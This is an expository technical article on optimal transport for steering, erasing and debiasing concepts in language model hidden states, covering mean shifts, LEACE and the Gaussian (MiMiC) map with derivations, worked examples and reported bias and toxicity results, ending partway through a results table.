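# Optimal transport maps for steering, erasing and debiasing concepts in neural representations

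## Concepts as distributions of hidden states, and what optimal transport does with them

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution of mass into another as efficiently as possible. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for moving earth from diggings to embankments, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it a more tractable form in 1942. Researchers now also apply it to the internal states of neural networks, mostly language models, to change how a network handles some property of text. For example, they may want a chatbot to write fewer insults, or a program that sorts job applications to stop relying on gender. The network's internal states for texts with the property form one cloud of points, and its states for texts without it form another. Optimal transport supplies the map that carries one cloud onto the other while moving the points as little as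 possible.

### Hidden states and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or representation, which the next layer takes as input.

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) define a concept as a yes-or-no property of strings, such as toxicity. The hidden states of the model's texts that have the property form one distribution over vectors, and those of the remaining texts form another. In practice, researchers work with two labelled sets of examples, usually containing only a few hundred sentences. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) use toxic sentences as the source and non-toxic sentences as the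 target. They run both sets through the model and average each coordinate over the tokens of a sentence, so that each sentence contributes one point per layer. Other methods keep only the last token. The two resulting sets of points reflect whatever distinguishes the collected sentences. If the toxic examples come from internet forums and the others from an encyclopedia, a map between the two sets will also change forum style into encyclopedia style.

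### Steering, erasure and debiasing

Steering changes hidden states while the model runs, so that its output shows more or less of a concept. It moves the states of one class, such as toxic text, to where the states of non-toxic text lie, and leaves the non-toxic states in place. Erasure changes the representations so that some family of predictors can no longer recover the concept from them, and it usually alters both classes. Erasure may be the wrong tool for toxicity, because removing the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text does not steer the model towards non-toxic text. Singh and colleagues point out that it could even make the model produce toxic text more often.

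Debiasing is steering or erasure applied to a protected attribute such as gender or race. Erasure often makes sense here. For example, a profession classifier should ignore gender rather than treat everyone as a man or everyone as a woman.

The simplest form of steering adds the mean difference. If $m_s$ is the mean hidden state of the source examples and $m_t$ that of the target examples, every source state $h$ becomes $h + (m_t - m_s)$. This moves the mean of the source distribution to the target mean without changing the distribution's shape.

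### What equal means achieve

An affine predictor computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, $w^\top h + b$. Representations are affinely guarded against a concept (many authors say linearly guarded) when no affine predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. Belrose et al. (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean.

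One direction follows from Jensen's inequality. Replacing a predictor's outputs within each class by their average never raises a convex loss, and that average depends only on the class mean. If the classes share a mean, the averaged predictor is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor. For the other direction, suppose the means differ. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the best constant guess is then not a minimum, because giving $w$ a small component along the mean difference lowers the loss.

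LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest affine change that equalizes the class means when one function is applied to every text, so it needs no labels at run time. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions in which the class means differ, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction. Singh and colleagues instead steer by changing only the source class, which requires identifying the states that belong to it. They showed that, under this restriction, the smallest affine change that equalizes the means adds the mean difference to every source state. This is because a map that shifts the mean of a set of points by a vector $d$ must move the points by an average squared distance of at least $\|d\|^2$, and it attains that minimum only by moving every point by $d$.

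Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After the edit, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. A profession classifier fitted to the original vectors was 79.3% accurate on those vectors and 77.3% accurate on the edited ones. The typical gap between men and women in true positive rate (the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to it) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158.

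In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) give one reason why equal means over a whole population can leave such gaps within a profession. In their medical example, hospitals share image vectors so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but the vectors should not disclose whether the patient has a chest tube, which is more common among patients with that diagnosis. Suppose that within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube have the same mean vector. The overall means for patients with and without a tube are then averages of the same two diagnosis means, with different weights. They are equal only if the diagnosis means are equal, and then no linear trace of the diagnosis is left. So whenever the attribute and the task are associated, the vectors cannot have equal means overall, equal means within each task label, and a useful linear signal for the task all at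 once. He and colleagues also note that guardedness holds on the sample used for fitting and only approximately on new data, and that nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept.

Nonlinear predictors succeed because a shift that equalizes the means changes nothing else about the two distributions, including their spread, the correlations between coordinates, and any separate clusters. The model that reads the shifted states is also nonlinear. Rodríguez and colleagues object to constant shifts because they can put states where the model never put any during training. They found that in Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, individual coordinates have different standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences, so a constant shift cannot make the two distributions match. Matching the full distributions requires a richer family of maps and a rule for choosing among them.

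### Monge, Kantorovich and Brenier

Write $\mu$ for the source distribution and $\nu$ for the target. A map $T$ pushes $\mu$ forward to $\nu$, written $T_\sharp\mu = \nu$, if drawing a point from $\mu$ and applying $T$ yields a point distributed as $\nu$. Equivalently, for every region $B$, the mass that $\nu$ gives to $B$ equals the mass that $\mu$ gives to the points which $T$ sends into $B$. Such a $T$ is a transport map. Monge's problem, with squared distance as the cost, is to find the cheapest one:

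$$\min_{T}\ \int \|x - T(x)\|^2 \, d\mu(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_\sharp \mu = \nu .$$

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) distinguishes two ways a solution can fail to exist. One is that there is no transport map at all. A map sends each point to one place, so it cannot split the mass of a single source point between two target points. This problem is very common with labelled texts. For example, no map can carry four source sentences of weight 1/4 each onto three target sentences of weight 1/3 each.

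In other cases transport maps exist but none is optimal. Suppose the source is spread evenly along a vertical segment, and the target is two copies of that segment, one a unit to the left and one a unit to the right, each with half the mass. The optimal plan sends half the mass at each height straight left and half straight right, at a transport cost of 1, but no map can split mass this way. A map can instead divide the segment into short cells, stretching the lower half of each cell over the matching cell on the left and the upper half over the matching cell on the right. As the cells get shorter, the cost approaches 1 but never reaches it.

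Kantorovich's remedy was to let mass split. In place of a map, one looks for a coupling, a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that goes from source point $i$ to target point $j$. Each row must add up to the mass of its source point and each column to the mass of its target point. Among all such tables one minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, \|x_i - y_j\|^2 .$$

This is a linear program, and a solution always exists. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) explains that for two samples of equal size with equal weights, some optimal coupling is a one-to-one matching, so a map achieves the optimum.

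The square root of the minimum is the Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2(\mu,\nu)$. It is a true distance, being zero only for identical distributions and obeying the triangle inequality. It also splits into two parts:

$$W_2(\mu,\nu)^2 = \|m_t - m_s\|^2 + W_2(\tilde\mu,\tilde\nu)^2 ,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\nu$ are the same distributions moved so that both have mean zero. The mean difference takes care of the first term. Whatever differs in shape sits in the second. If the two clouds have the same shape, the second term vanishes and adding the mean difference is the optimal transport map. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, take this as their starting point: ordinary steering already is optimal transport, under the assumption that the two classes differ in nothing but their means.

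Yann Brenier proved the central result on when the optimal coupling reduces to a map in 1987, and several others reached variants of it at about the same time. If both distributions have finite second moments and the source has a density, meaning that its mass does not sit on isolated points or thin sheets, then there is exactly one optimal transport map (up to a set of zero mass), and it is the gradient of a convex function, $T = \nabla\varphi$.

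The proof begins by expanding the square, $\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\langle x, y\rangle$. The two distributions fix the averages of the first two terms, so the optimal coupling is the one with the largest average inner product $\langle x,y\rangle$. Linear programming duality then gives a convex function $\varphi$ and a second function $\psi$ with $\varphi(x)+\psi(y)\ge\langle x,y\rangle$ everywhere, and equality at every pair the optimal coupling uses. Equality means that $y$ is a subgradient of $\varphi$ at $x$. A convex function has a single subgradient at all points outside a set of volume zero. A source with a density puts no mass on that set, so the coupling sends each $x$ outside it to a single $y$.

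Gradients of convex functions generalize increasing functions to many dimensions. If $T$ is such a gradient, then $\langle T(x)-T(x'),\, x-x'\rangle \ge 0$ for any two points $x$ and $x'$, so the map never reverses the direction from one point to the other. Being a gradient is a stricter condition than this inequality. A rotation by 30 degrees satisfies the inequality but is not a gradient, so the optimal map contains no unnecessary rotation. For two Gaussians, the optimal map has a closed form.

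The density assumption is an idealization for language. There are only countably many finite strings, so strictly speaking, neither the hidden states of all possible texts nor any sample of them has a density. Researchers treat the sample as a draw from a smooth distribution and estimate that distribution's map. They need some such assumption because a matching between two samples only determines where the sampled points go, not where to send the hidden state of a new sentence.

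### The one-dimensional case, with numbers

On a line the solution is explicit. Let $F_\mu(x)$ be the share of the source at or below $x$, and let $Q_\nu(r)$ be the target's quantile function, the smallest number that has at least a share $r$ of the target at or below it. Then

$$T(x) = Q_\nu\big(F_\mu(x)\big).$$

A point at the 30th percentile of the source goes to the 30th percentile of the target. The formula gives a transport map whenever no single point of the source has positive probability. It also works for two samples of equal size without ties, where it amounts to sorting both and pairing them by rank.

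For example, the source numbers 0, 1, 2 and 5 have mean 2, and the target numbers 4, 5, 9 and 10 have mean 7, so the means differ by 5.

| Source number | Share of source at or below it | Transport map sends it to | Mean shift sends it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The squared movements under the transport map are 16, 16, 49 and 25, which average 26.5. No other pairing has a lower average. For instance, swapping the destinations of 1 and 2 raises their joint cost from 65 to 73. In general, if $x < x'$ and $y < y'$, the crossed pairing costs $2(x'-x)(y'-y)$ more than the ordered one, so removing crossings one at a time lowers the cost until the ranks agree. Peyré proves that matching by rank is optimal for every strictly convex cost.

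The mean shift has a transport cost of 25, 1.5 less than the transport map's. The difference is the second term of the decomposition above, which comes from correcting the shape of the distribution. As the table shows, the mean shift puts two of the four numbers at 6 and 7, inside a gap between 5 and 9 where the target has nothing. After this shift, both sets have mean 7, so a logistic regression fitted to the eight numbers would output a constant. Yet the rule "source if between 5.5 and 8, otherwise target" classifies six of the eight correctly. After the transport map, the two sets are identical, so no rule can tell them apart better than chance. LEACE, given the original eight numbers, would send all of them to their common mean, 4.5, because on a line there is no other direction to preserve.

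Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so sorting can't find the optimal map between two distributions of them. Applying the one-dimensional map to each coordinate separately takes little compute, but it matches only the distribution of each coordinate, not how the coordinates vary together.

### Why move the points as little as possible

The condition $T_\sharp\mu=\nu$ doesn't determine which source state maps to which target state. There are 24 ways to pair four source points with four target points, and all of them reproduce the target distribution exactly. The pairing matters because a hidden state encodes much besides the concept, such as topic, grammar and what comes next. A map that scrambled the points could turn the state of a rude sentence about football into that of a polite one about cooking. Optimal transport chooses the map that moves the states least overall, on the assumption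 that this other information survives when states stay close to where they were. Abdullaev and colleagues accordingly describe it as a way to define the "least disruptive" alignment.

Erasure experiments give some direct evidence that smaller edits do less harm. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, once with LEACE and once with spectral attribute removal, an older method that can also equalize class means but does not minimize the edit. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with the older method. Predicting from token frequencies alone gives a loss of 2.90. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. The larger edit raised the loss more in all seven models they tested.

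Euclidean distance is nonetheless only a proxy for harm, which depends on how the model's output changes. A short step in one direction may change the output much more than a long step in another. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two hidden states lead to the same output distribution and so are behaviourally equivalent, however far apart they are.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a small step $\delta$ at an intermediate layer changes the next-token probabilities. The change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$. The matrix $G = J^\top H J$ combines the sensitivity of the final layer to the intermediate one ($J$) with the sensitivity of the token probabilities to the final layer ($H$).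 Euclidean distance corresponds to replacing $G$ by the identity matrix. In tests on verb endings, such as turning "run" into "runs", the Euclidean version disturbed unrelated token probabilities more than steering under $G$ for the same change in the concept, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. For a mean-difference method, the corresponding factors were 1.4, 2.2 and 1.8, though it disturbed those probabilities less than steering under $G$ in roughly three cases out of ten. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers, and verb endings are a far narrower concept than toxicity.

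In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for sums over weekdays, months, letters and ages ("What day is four days after Monday?"). They fitted one curve through the average hidden state for each answer and another through the average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had correlations of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. Straight-line distance between hidden states tracked distance along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months and 0.36 for ages. Moving a state in a straight line from one weekday to another also made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. For transport maps, this matters mainly at partial steering strength, when a state stops partway along the line. At full strength, an accurate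 map lands among states that target texts produce, although which of those states it picks still depends on the distance used.

The choice of distance affects some methods more than others. Belrose and colleagues showed that LEACE minimizes the average squared edit for every inner product at once, so reweighting the directions would not change it, as long as the weights are the same at every point. The same is true of the mean difference, by the same argument that makes it optimal for Euclidean distance. In one dimension, matching points in sorted order is optimal for any convex cost. But in many dimensions, stretching some directions relative to others can change which target is nearest to a given source point, and so change the optimal full transport map.

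## The Gaussian map: matching mean and covariance

Adding the mean difference moves a cloud of hidden states without changing its shape. The next simplest option is an affine map that also stretches the cloud, so that the moved states have the target's covariance as well as its mean. The diagonal of a covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. Singh and colleagues derived the affine map that matches the mean and covariance while moving the states the least, and named it MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". The same formula gives the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions, hence the name Gaussian map, although hidden states need not be Gaussian.

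### The cost of an affine map

The mean shift is the cheapest affine way to equalize the means when only the source states move. Adding a covariance condition requires the cost of a general affine map, which sends each source state $h$ to $Wh + b$ for some matrix $W$ and vector $b$. Matching the means forces $b = m_t - W m_s$, so the map has the form

$$T(h) = m_t + W(h - m_s).$$

Write $S$ for the covariance of the source. Since $h - m_s$ averages to zero, the average squared movement splits into two terms:

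$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - T(h)\|^2 = \|m_t - m_s\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big((I-W)\,S\,(I-W)^\top\big),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term does not depend on $W$. The second is the average squared length of $(I-W)(h-m_s)$, so it cannot be negative, and it vanishes when $W$ is the identity, which gives the mean shift.

If the source varies in every direction, $S$ has full rank and $W$ is the only optimal matrix. Otherwise, $W$ can do anything in the directions in which the source never varies without changing where the source states go. This lack of full rank is common in practice, because the states of a few hundred sentences cannot vary in thousands of independent directions.

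### Adding the covariance constraint

Now let $S'$ be the covariance of the target. A map with matrix $W$ turns the covariance $S$ into $WSW^\top$, so the new requirement is $WSW^\top = S'$. Expanding the second term of the cost under this constraint gives

$$\operatorname{tr} S + \operatorname{tr} S' - 2\operatorname{tr}(WS).$$

Only the last part depends on $W$, so the optimal map maximizes $\operatorname{tr}(WS)$, the average inner product between a source state and its image after subtracting their respective means. Brenier's theorem also relies on maximizing this quantity.

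Many matrices satisfy the constraint. Suppose both covariances have full rank, and let $S^{1/2}$ be the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is $S$. Then $WSW^\top = S'$ holds exactly when

$$W = S'^{1/2}\, Q\, S^{-1/2}$$

for some orthogonal matrix $Q$, that is, a rotation with or without a reflection. Substituting this gives $\operatorname{tr}(WS) = \operatorname{tr}(Q\,S^{1/2}S'^{1/2})$, and the task is to find the best $Q$.

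Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, solve this problem with the polar decomposition, which writes an invertible matrix as a symmetric positive definite matrix times an orthogonal one. Here $S^{1/2}S'^{1/2} = KV$, with $V$ orthogonal and

$$K = \big(S^{1/2} S' S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

The trace becomes $\operatorname{tr}(VQK)$. In a basis of eigenvectors of $K$, it equals $\sum_i r_{ii} k_i$, where the $k_i$ are the positive eigenvalues of $K$ and the $r_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $VQ$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum is therefore at most $\operatorname{tr} K$, and it reaches this value only when $VQ$ is the identity. Solving for $W$ gives

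$$W = S^{-1/2}\big(S^{1/2} S' S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2} S^{-1/2}.$$

This matrix is symmetric and positive definite, so the map stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes and adds no rotation. The map is the gradient of a convex quadratic function, as Brenier's theorem requires. No other positive definite matrix $W$ satisfies the constraint $WSW = S'$, because the constraint implies $(S^{1/2}WS^{1/2})^2 = S^{1/2}S'S^{1/2}$, and a positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root.

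The proof in Singh and colleagues' appendix reaches the correct formula, but it wrongly treats the problem as convex and wrongly says that the constraints alone determine $W$. The problem is not convex because if $W$ meets the covariance constraint, so does $-W$, but their midpoint, zero, does not. The constraints also allow more than one $W$. When both covariances are the identity, for example, every rotation about the mean meets them, though only the identity matrix adds no transport cost beyond that of the mean shift.

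### Whitening followed by recoloring

A more familiar way to match covariances is to whiten the source and then recolor it. Whitening multiplies the centred states by $S^{-1/2}$, giving them identity covariance, and recoloring multiplies the result by $S'^{1/2}$. This is the case $Q = I$ of the formula above.

For Gaussians, each of the two steps is optimal on its own. *GradNetOT* (2025), for example, tests a method for learning transport maps against whitening, the known optimal map to a standard Gaussian. The combination of the two steps is generally not optimal, because the product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. *Wasserstein Style Transfer* (2019), which applies the Gaussian map to image features, notes that the combination agrees with the Gaussian map when $S$ and $S'$ commute, that is, when the two clouds share a set of perpendicular principal axes.

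A small example shows the difference. Let both means be zero, and let the target ellipse be the source ellipse turned by 45 degrees:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S' = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two recipes give

$$W_{\text{recolor}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & 1 \\ 0.33 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{Gaussian}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.73 & 0.49 \\ 0.49 & 1.70 \end{pmatrix}.$$

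Both maps reproduce $S'$ exactly, but the average squared movement is 4 for whitening and recoloring and about 3.51 for the Gaussian map. The Gaussian map moves the states less because it rotates the whitened states by 14 degrees before recoloring them. Overall, it stretches the cloud by a factor of 1.90 along one axis and shrinks it to 0.53 of its width along the perpendicular axis. A bad choice of $Q$ moves the states much farther. Reversing the sign of the recoloring matrix still matches the covariance but raises the average squared movement to 36.

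### The closed form for Gaussians, with numbers

A mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian completely. An affine map of a Gaussian is again Gaussian, so this map carries a Gaussian source exactly onto a Gaussian target. Since it is also the gradient of a convex function, it is the optimal transport map, and its cost is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance:

$$W_2^2 = \|m_t - m_s\|^2 + \operatorname{tr} S + \operatorname{tr} S' - 2\operatorname{tr}\big(S^{1/2}S'S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

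Knott and Smith (1984), in *On the optimal mapping of distributions*, studied the general problem of mapping one distribution to another with the least expected squared distance, and gave a sufficient condition for the optimum. Singh and colleagues cite them for the Gaussian case and note that its solution is identical to MiMiC. Bhatia and colleagues credit the distance formula to Olkin and Pukelsheim and to Dowson and Landau. The covariance part of the formula is also the squared Bures distance, which physicists use to compare quantum states.

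If the covariances are equal, then $K = S$ and $W = I$, so the map translates every point by the mean difference. Conversely, if $W = I$, then $S' = WSW = S$.

Suppose instead that the source has mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$, and the target has mean $(3,0)$ and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(1,9)$. Diagonal matrices commute, so each diagonal entry of $W$ is just a ratio of standard deviations, $1/2$ and $3/1$:

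$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T(2,1) = (3,0) + (1,3) = (4,3).$$

The point $(2,1)$ lies one standard deviation above the source mean in each coordinate, and $(4,3)$ lies one standard deviation above the target mean in each. The mean shift instead sends $(2,1)$ to $(5,1)$, which is two standard deviations above the target mean in the first coordinate but only a third of one in the second.

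The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is $9 + (2-1)^2 + (1-3)^2 = 14$, where 9 comes from the means and 5 from the standard deviations. The mean shift moves every point by a squared distance of 9. The Gaussian map moves different points by different distances. For example, it moves $(2,1)$ by a squared distance of 8, and it moves $(-2,-1)$ to $(2,-3)$, a squared distance of 20.

### What holds without Gaussian data

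Nothing in the derivation of $W$ used Gaussian data. Whatever the source distribution, its image has the target's mean and covariance, as long as the variances are finite and $S$ has full rank. A short argument shows that the map is also the cheapest way to achieve this, even against nonlinear competitors. Take any coupling of any two distributions with these moments, and let $x$ and $y$ be a coupled source and target state with the means subtracted. Since $\|W^{1/2}x - W^{-1/2}y\|^2$ cannot be negative,

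$$2\langle x, y\rangle \le x^\top W x + y^\top W^{-1} y.$$

The right-hand side averages to $\operatorname{tr}(WS) + \operatorname{tr}(W^{-1}S')$, and both traces equal $\operatorname{tr} K$ because $S' = WSW$. The average inner product is therefore at most $\operatorname{tr} K$, so the average squared distance is at least the value in the Gaussian formula. This is the Gelbrich bound (Gelbrich, 1990). Equality requires $y = Wx$ for almost every coupled pair.

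Singh and colleagues proved that the map is optimal among affine maps. The bound shows that it is also optimal among all procedures that give the source states the target's mean and covariance, because each such procedure couples the source to its own output and so has a transport cost no lower than the bound. Quirke and Belrose (2025) rely on this stronger result in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* when they choose a common mean and covariance for several classes.

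The Gaussian map can match the target's mean and covariance without reproducing its distribution. In the earlier example, the source numbers 0, 1, 2 and 5 have variance 3.5 and the target numbers 4, 5, 9 and 10 have variance 6.5, so the map multiplies deviations from the mean by about 1.36 and sends the source to 4.27, 5.64, 7 and 11.09. The average squared movement is 25.46, between the 25 of the mean shift and the 26.5 of the full transport map. Two of the four numbers still land in the target's gap between 5 and 9, so the rule that assigns numbers between 5.5 and 8 to the source works as well as it did after the mean shift. Quirke and Belrose showed that equal means and covariances prevent any polynomial predictor of degree two or less from recovering the concept, but more flexible predictors may still recover it.

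The equality condition requires the target to be the image of the source under this particular affine map. The two distributions must therefore have the same shape up to an affine change, but that is not enough. Suppose the source is uniform over a square and the target is uniform over the same square rotated by 45 degrees about its center. They have the same mean and covariance, so the Gaussian map leaves the source unchanged, even though a rotation would carry it exactly onto the target.

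del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the basis to compare multivariate distributions*, determined when this problem cannot arise. They start from one distribution with mean zero and identity covariance, and form a family by stretching it with positive definite matrices and shifting it. The Gaussian map is exact between every two members of the family if and only if the starting distribution looks the same from every direction. Such families are called elliptical, and the Gaussians are one of them. Their theorem corrects a claim from 2016, repeated in two later papers, that the map is exact within any family built in this way.

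Two elliptical distributions with the same mean and covariance can still differ in how their mass is spread between centre and tails. The Gaussian map between them leaves every point in place, so it does nothing to reduce this difference. *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (Ansari and Rüschendorf, 2026) calculates how much the difference adds to the squared Wasserstein distance. In one case, a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed Student distribution with three degrees of freedom have the same mean and covariance in 100 dimensions. When that covariance has two distinct eigenvalues and a total variance of 10,000, the squared distance is about 3,300. Distributions can therefore be far apart despite having the same mean and covariance, even if both are smooth and have a single peak.

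### Expected bias by neighbors

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg observed in 2019 that representations may still cluster by gender after debiasing, so that a word's or text's nearest neighbors reveal the attribute. Singh and colleagues turned this observation into a quantity that they could analyse. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two independent draws from the source class, and $y$ an independent draw from the target class. The expected bias by neighbors is

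$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}\,\|x - x'\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|x - y\|^2 \,\Big| .$$

It is zero when a source state is on average as far from other source states as from target states.

Singh and colleagues proved that the Gaussian map makes it zero for any distribution with finite variances. For two independent vectors $u$ and $v$ with means $m_u, m_v$ and covariances $S_u, S_v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u - v\|^2 = \|m_u - m_v\|^2 + \operatorname{tr} S_u + \operatorname{tr} S_v .$$

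After the map, the source and target states both have mean $m_t$ and covariance $S'$, so both averages in the definition equal $2\operatorname{tr} S'$ and the bias is zero. After a mean shift, the first average is $2\operatorname{tr} S$ and the second is $\operatorname{tr} S + \operatorname{tr} S'$, which leaves a bias of $|\operatorname{tr} S - \operatorname{tr} S'|$. For the covariances $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(1,9)$, the bias is 5.

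The guarantee is weaker than you would expect from its name, because once the means agree, the quantity depends only on total variance. A much cruder map would also bring it to zero. In the same example, shifting the source to the target mean and multiplying all deviations from that mean by $\sqrt{2}$ changes the source covariance to $\operatorname{diag}(8,2)$. This has the same total variance as the target's $\operatorname{diag}(1,9)$, but the two clouds are still elongated in different directions. The quantity can even be zero when the means differ, if the source has enough extra variance to offset the distance between them. An affine predictor could then still detect the concept.

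An average over all pairs also depends little on near neighbors, because most pairs in a large sample are far apart. Suppose the source forms four tight clusters at the corners of a square, and the target forms four equally tight ones at the corners of the same square rotated by 45 degrees. The means and covariances match, so the Gaussian map moves nothing and the expected bias by neighbors is zero, but each state's nearest neighbors all lie in its own cluster and therefore in its own class. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighborhoods may still encode bias, and in their experiments they also counted how many of a text's nearest neighbors had the same gender label.

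### Deciding which states to move

All of these guarantees assume that the map moves every source state and no target state, which requires knowing the class of each input. The class is known for the labelled examples used for fitting, but generally not for new inputs. During text generation, it may not even be well defined, since the first few words of a sentence may fit a toxic continuation as well as a harmless one. No single function of the hidden state can fully replace the label if both classes can produce the same state, because the function would have to move that state in one case and leave it in place in the other.

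Singh and colleagues chose which states to move in two ways. For biographies labelled by gender, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the source class, then moved the states it assigned to that class. The network was right for 96.8% of held-out biographies. For toxicity during generation, they moved a state whenever it was closer to the source mean than to the target mean. They report that this rule worked better for toxicity than trained classifiers.

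The nearest-mean rule uses only the position along the mean difference. For the Gaussians with means $(0,0)$ and $(3,0)$ above, it classifies a state by whether its first coordinate is below 1.5. It would miss 23% of the source states and wrongly move 7% of the target states. Because of these errors, neither the means nor the covariances match exactly after steering.

The Gaussian map can distort wrongly moved states more than a mean shift does. The target state $(1,3)$ is closer to the source mean, so the rule would move it. The mean shift would send it to $(4,3)$, well inside the target cloud. The Gaussian map would send it to $(3.5, 9)$, where the second coordinate is three standard deviations from the target mean. The matrix $W$ stretches that coordinate by a factor of 3 because the source is too narrow there, but the target states already have the right width. If the map moved all target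 states, the variance of their second coordinate would rise from 9 to 81. Consistent with this, applying the Gaussian map to every state in Singh and colleagues' toxicity experiments harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text much more than applying the mean shift to every state.

Even with perfect labels, a map that depends on the label can add information about it. Suppose source states are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and target states are 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. If the two classes are equally common, the best guess of the class from a state's value is right 62.5% of the time. The Gaussian map sends the source values to about 0.32 and 1.18, which matches the target's mean and variance. Since the target values are still 0 and 1, a classifier can then identify the class every time by checking whether the value is a whole number.

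Quirke and Belrose describe the same effect for images. Pixel values fill a box with fixed limits, and applying a separate affine map to each class slants the box differently, which a sufficiently expressive network can learn to recognize. EleutherAI, a research group whose members helped develop LEACE, warns of this on its blog, where it presents a version of LEACE that uses the true label of every input. It advises against training deep networks on representations edited this way and recommends ordinary LEACE for that purpose. The danger is probably smaller when steering a model whose weights stay fixed, since no part of the model learns to exploit the traces of the edit.

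## The Gaussian map applied to bias, toxicity and stored facts

Singh and colleagues compared the mean shift with the Gaussian map on three problems: gender bias in a profession classifier, dialect bias in a sentiment classifier, and toxic text from a language model. Their 2024 experiments used BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced, but the comparison is still informative because both maps use the same labelled examples and differ only in whether they match the covariance. Other researchers have since tested the Gaussian map on somewhat newer models, with weaker results, and have also used it to change individual facts stored in a model.

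### Gender in biographies

The biographies cover 28 professions and come from the dataset on which Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE. Singh and colleagues represented each biography as one vector from the model's last layer. For GPT-2 and Llama 2 they used the state of the last token, and for BERT the state of a marker that opens every text. They compressed the Llama 2 vectors to 768 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They used the small neural network described above to guess which biographies were men's, moved those vectors onto the women's, and trained a logistic regression on the edited vectors to predict the profession. In preliminary experiments, the choice of target gender made little difference.

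They measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap. If the classifier recognizes 80% of male surgeons and 65% of female surgeons, for example, the gap for surgeons is 0.15. They combined the gaps for the 28 professions by taking their root mean square, so that gaps in favor of men and of women do not cancel. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight. One profession with a gap of 0.5 and 27 with none would yield 0.094. The measure does not count people whom the classifier wrongly places in a profession.

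The table gives this number and the accuracy on professions for each model. It also includes a post-processing method by Xian and colleagues, which adjusts the classifier's predictions rather than the vectors. This method did not converge for Llama 2.

| Edit | BERT: gap, accuracy | GPT-2: gap, accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155, 79.9% | 0.168, 67.6% | 0.143, 78.6% |
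| LEACE | 0.137, 79.7% | 0.093, 67.0% | 0.133, 79.5% |
| Post-processing | 0.146, 74.2% | 0.112, 62.7% | – |
| Mean shift | 0.141, 79.7% | 0.094, 67.0% | 0.139, 79.7% |
| Gaussian map | 0.093, 78.5% | 0.070, 66.0% | 0.085, 78.3% |

The Gaussian map leaves the smallest gap for all three models and lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The mean shift barely reduces the gap for Llama 2 and does only slightly better for BERT. For GPT-2, however, matching the means accounts for about three quarters of the Gaussian map's improvement. Singh and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no estimate of variation between runs.

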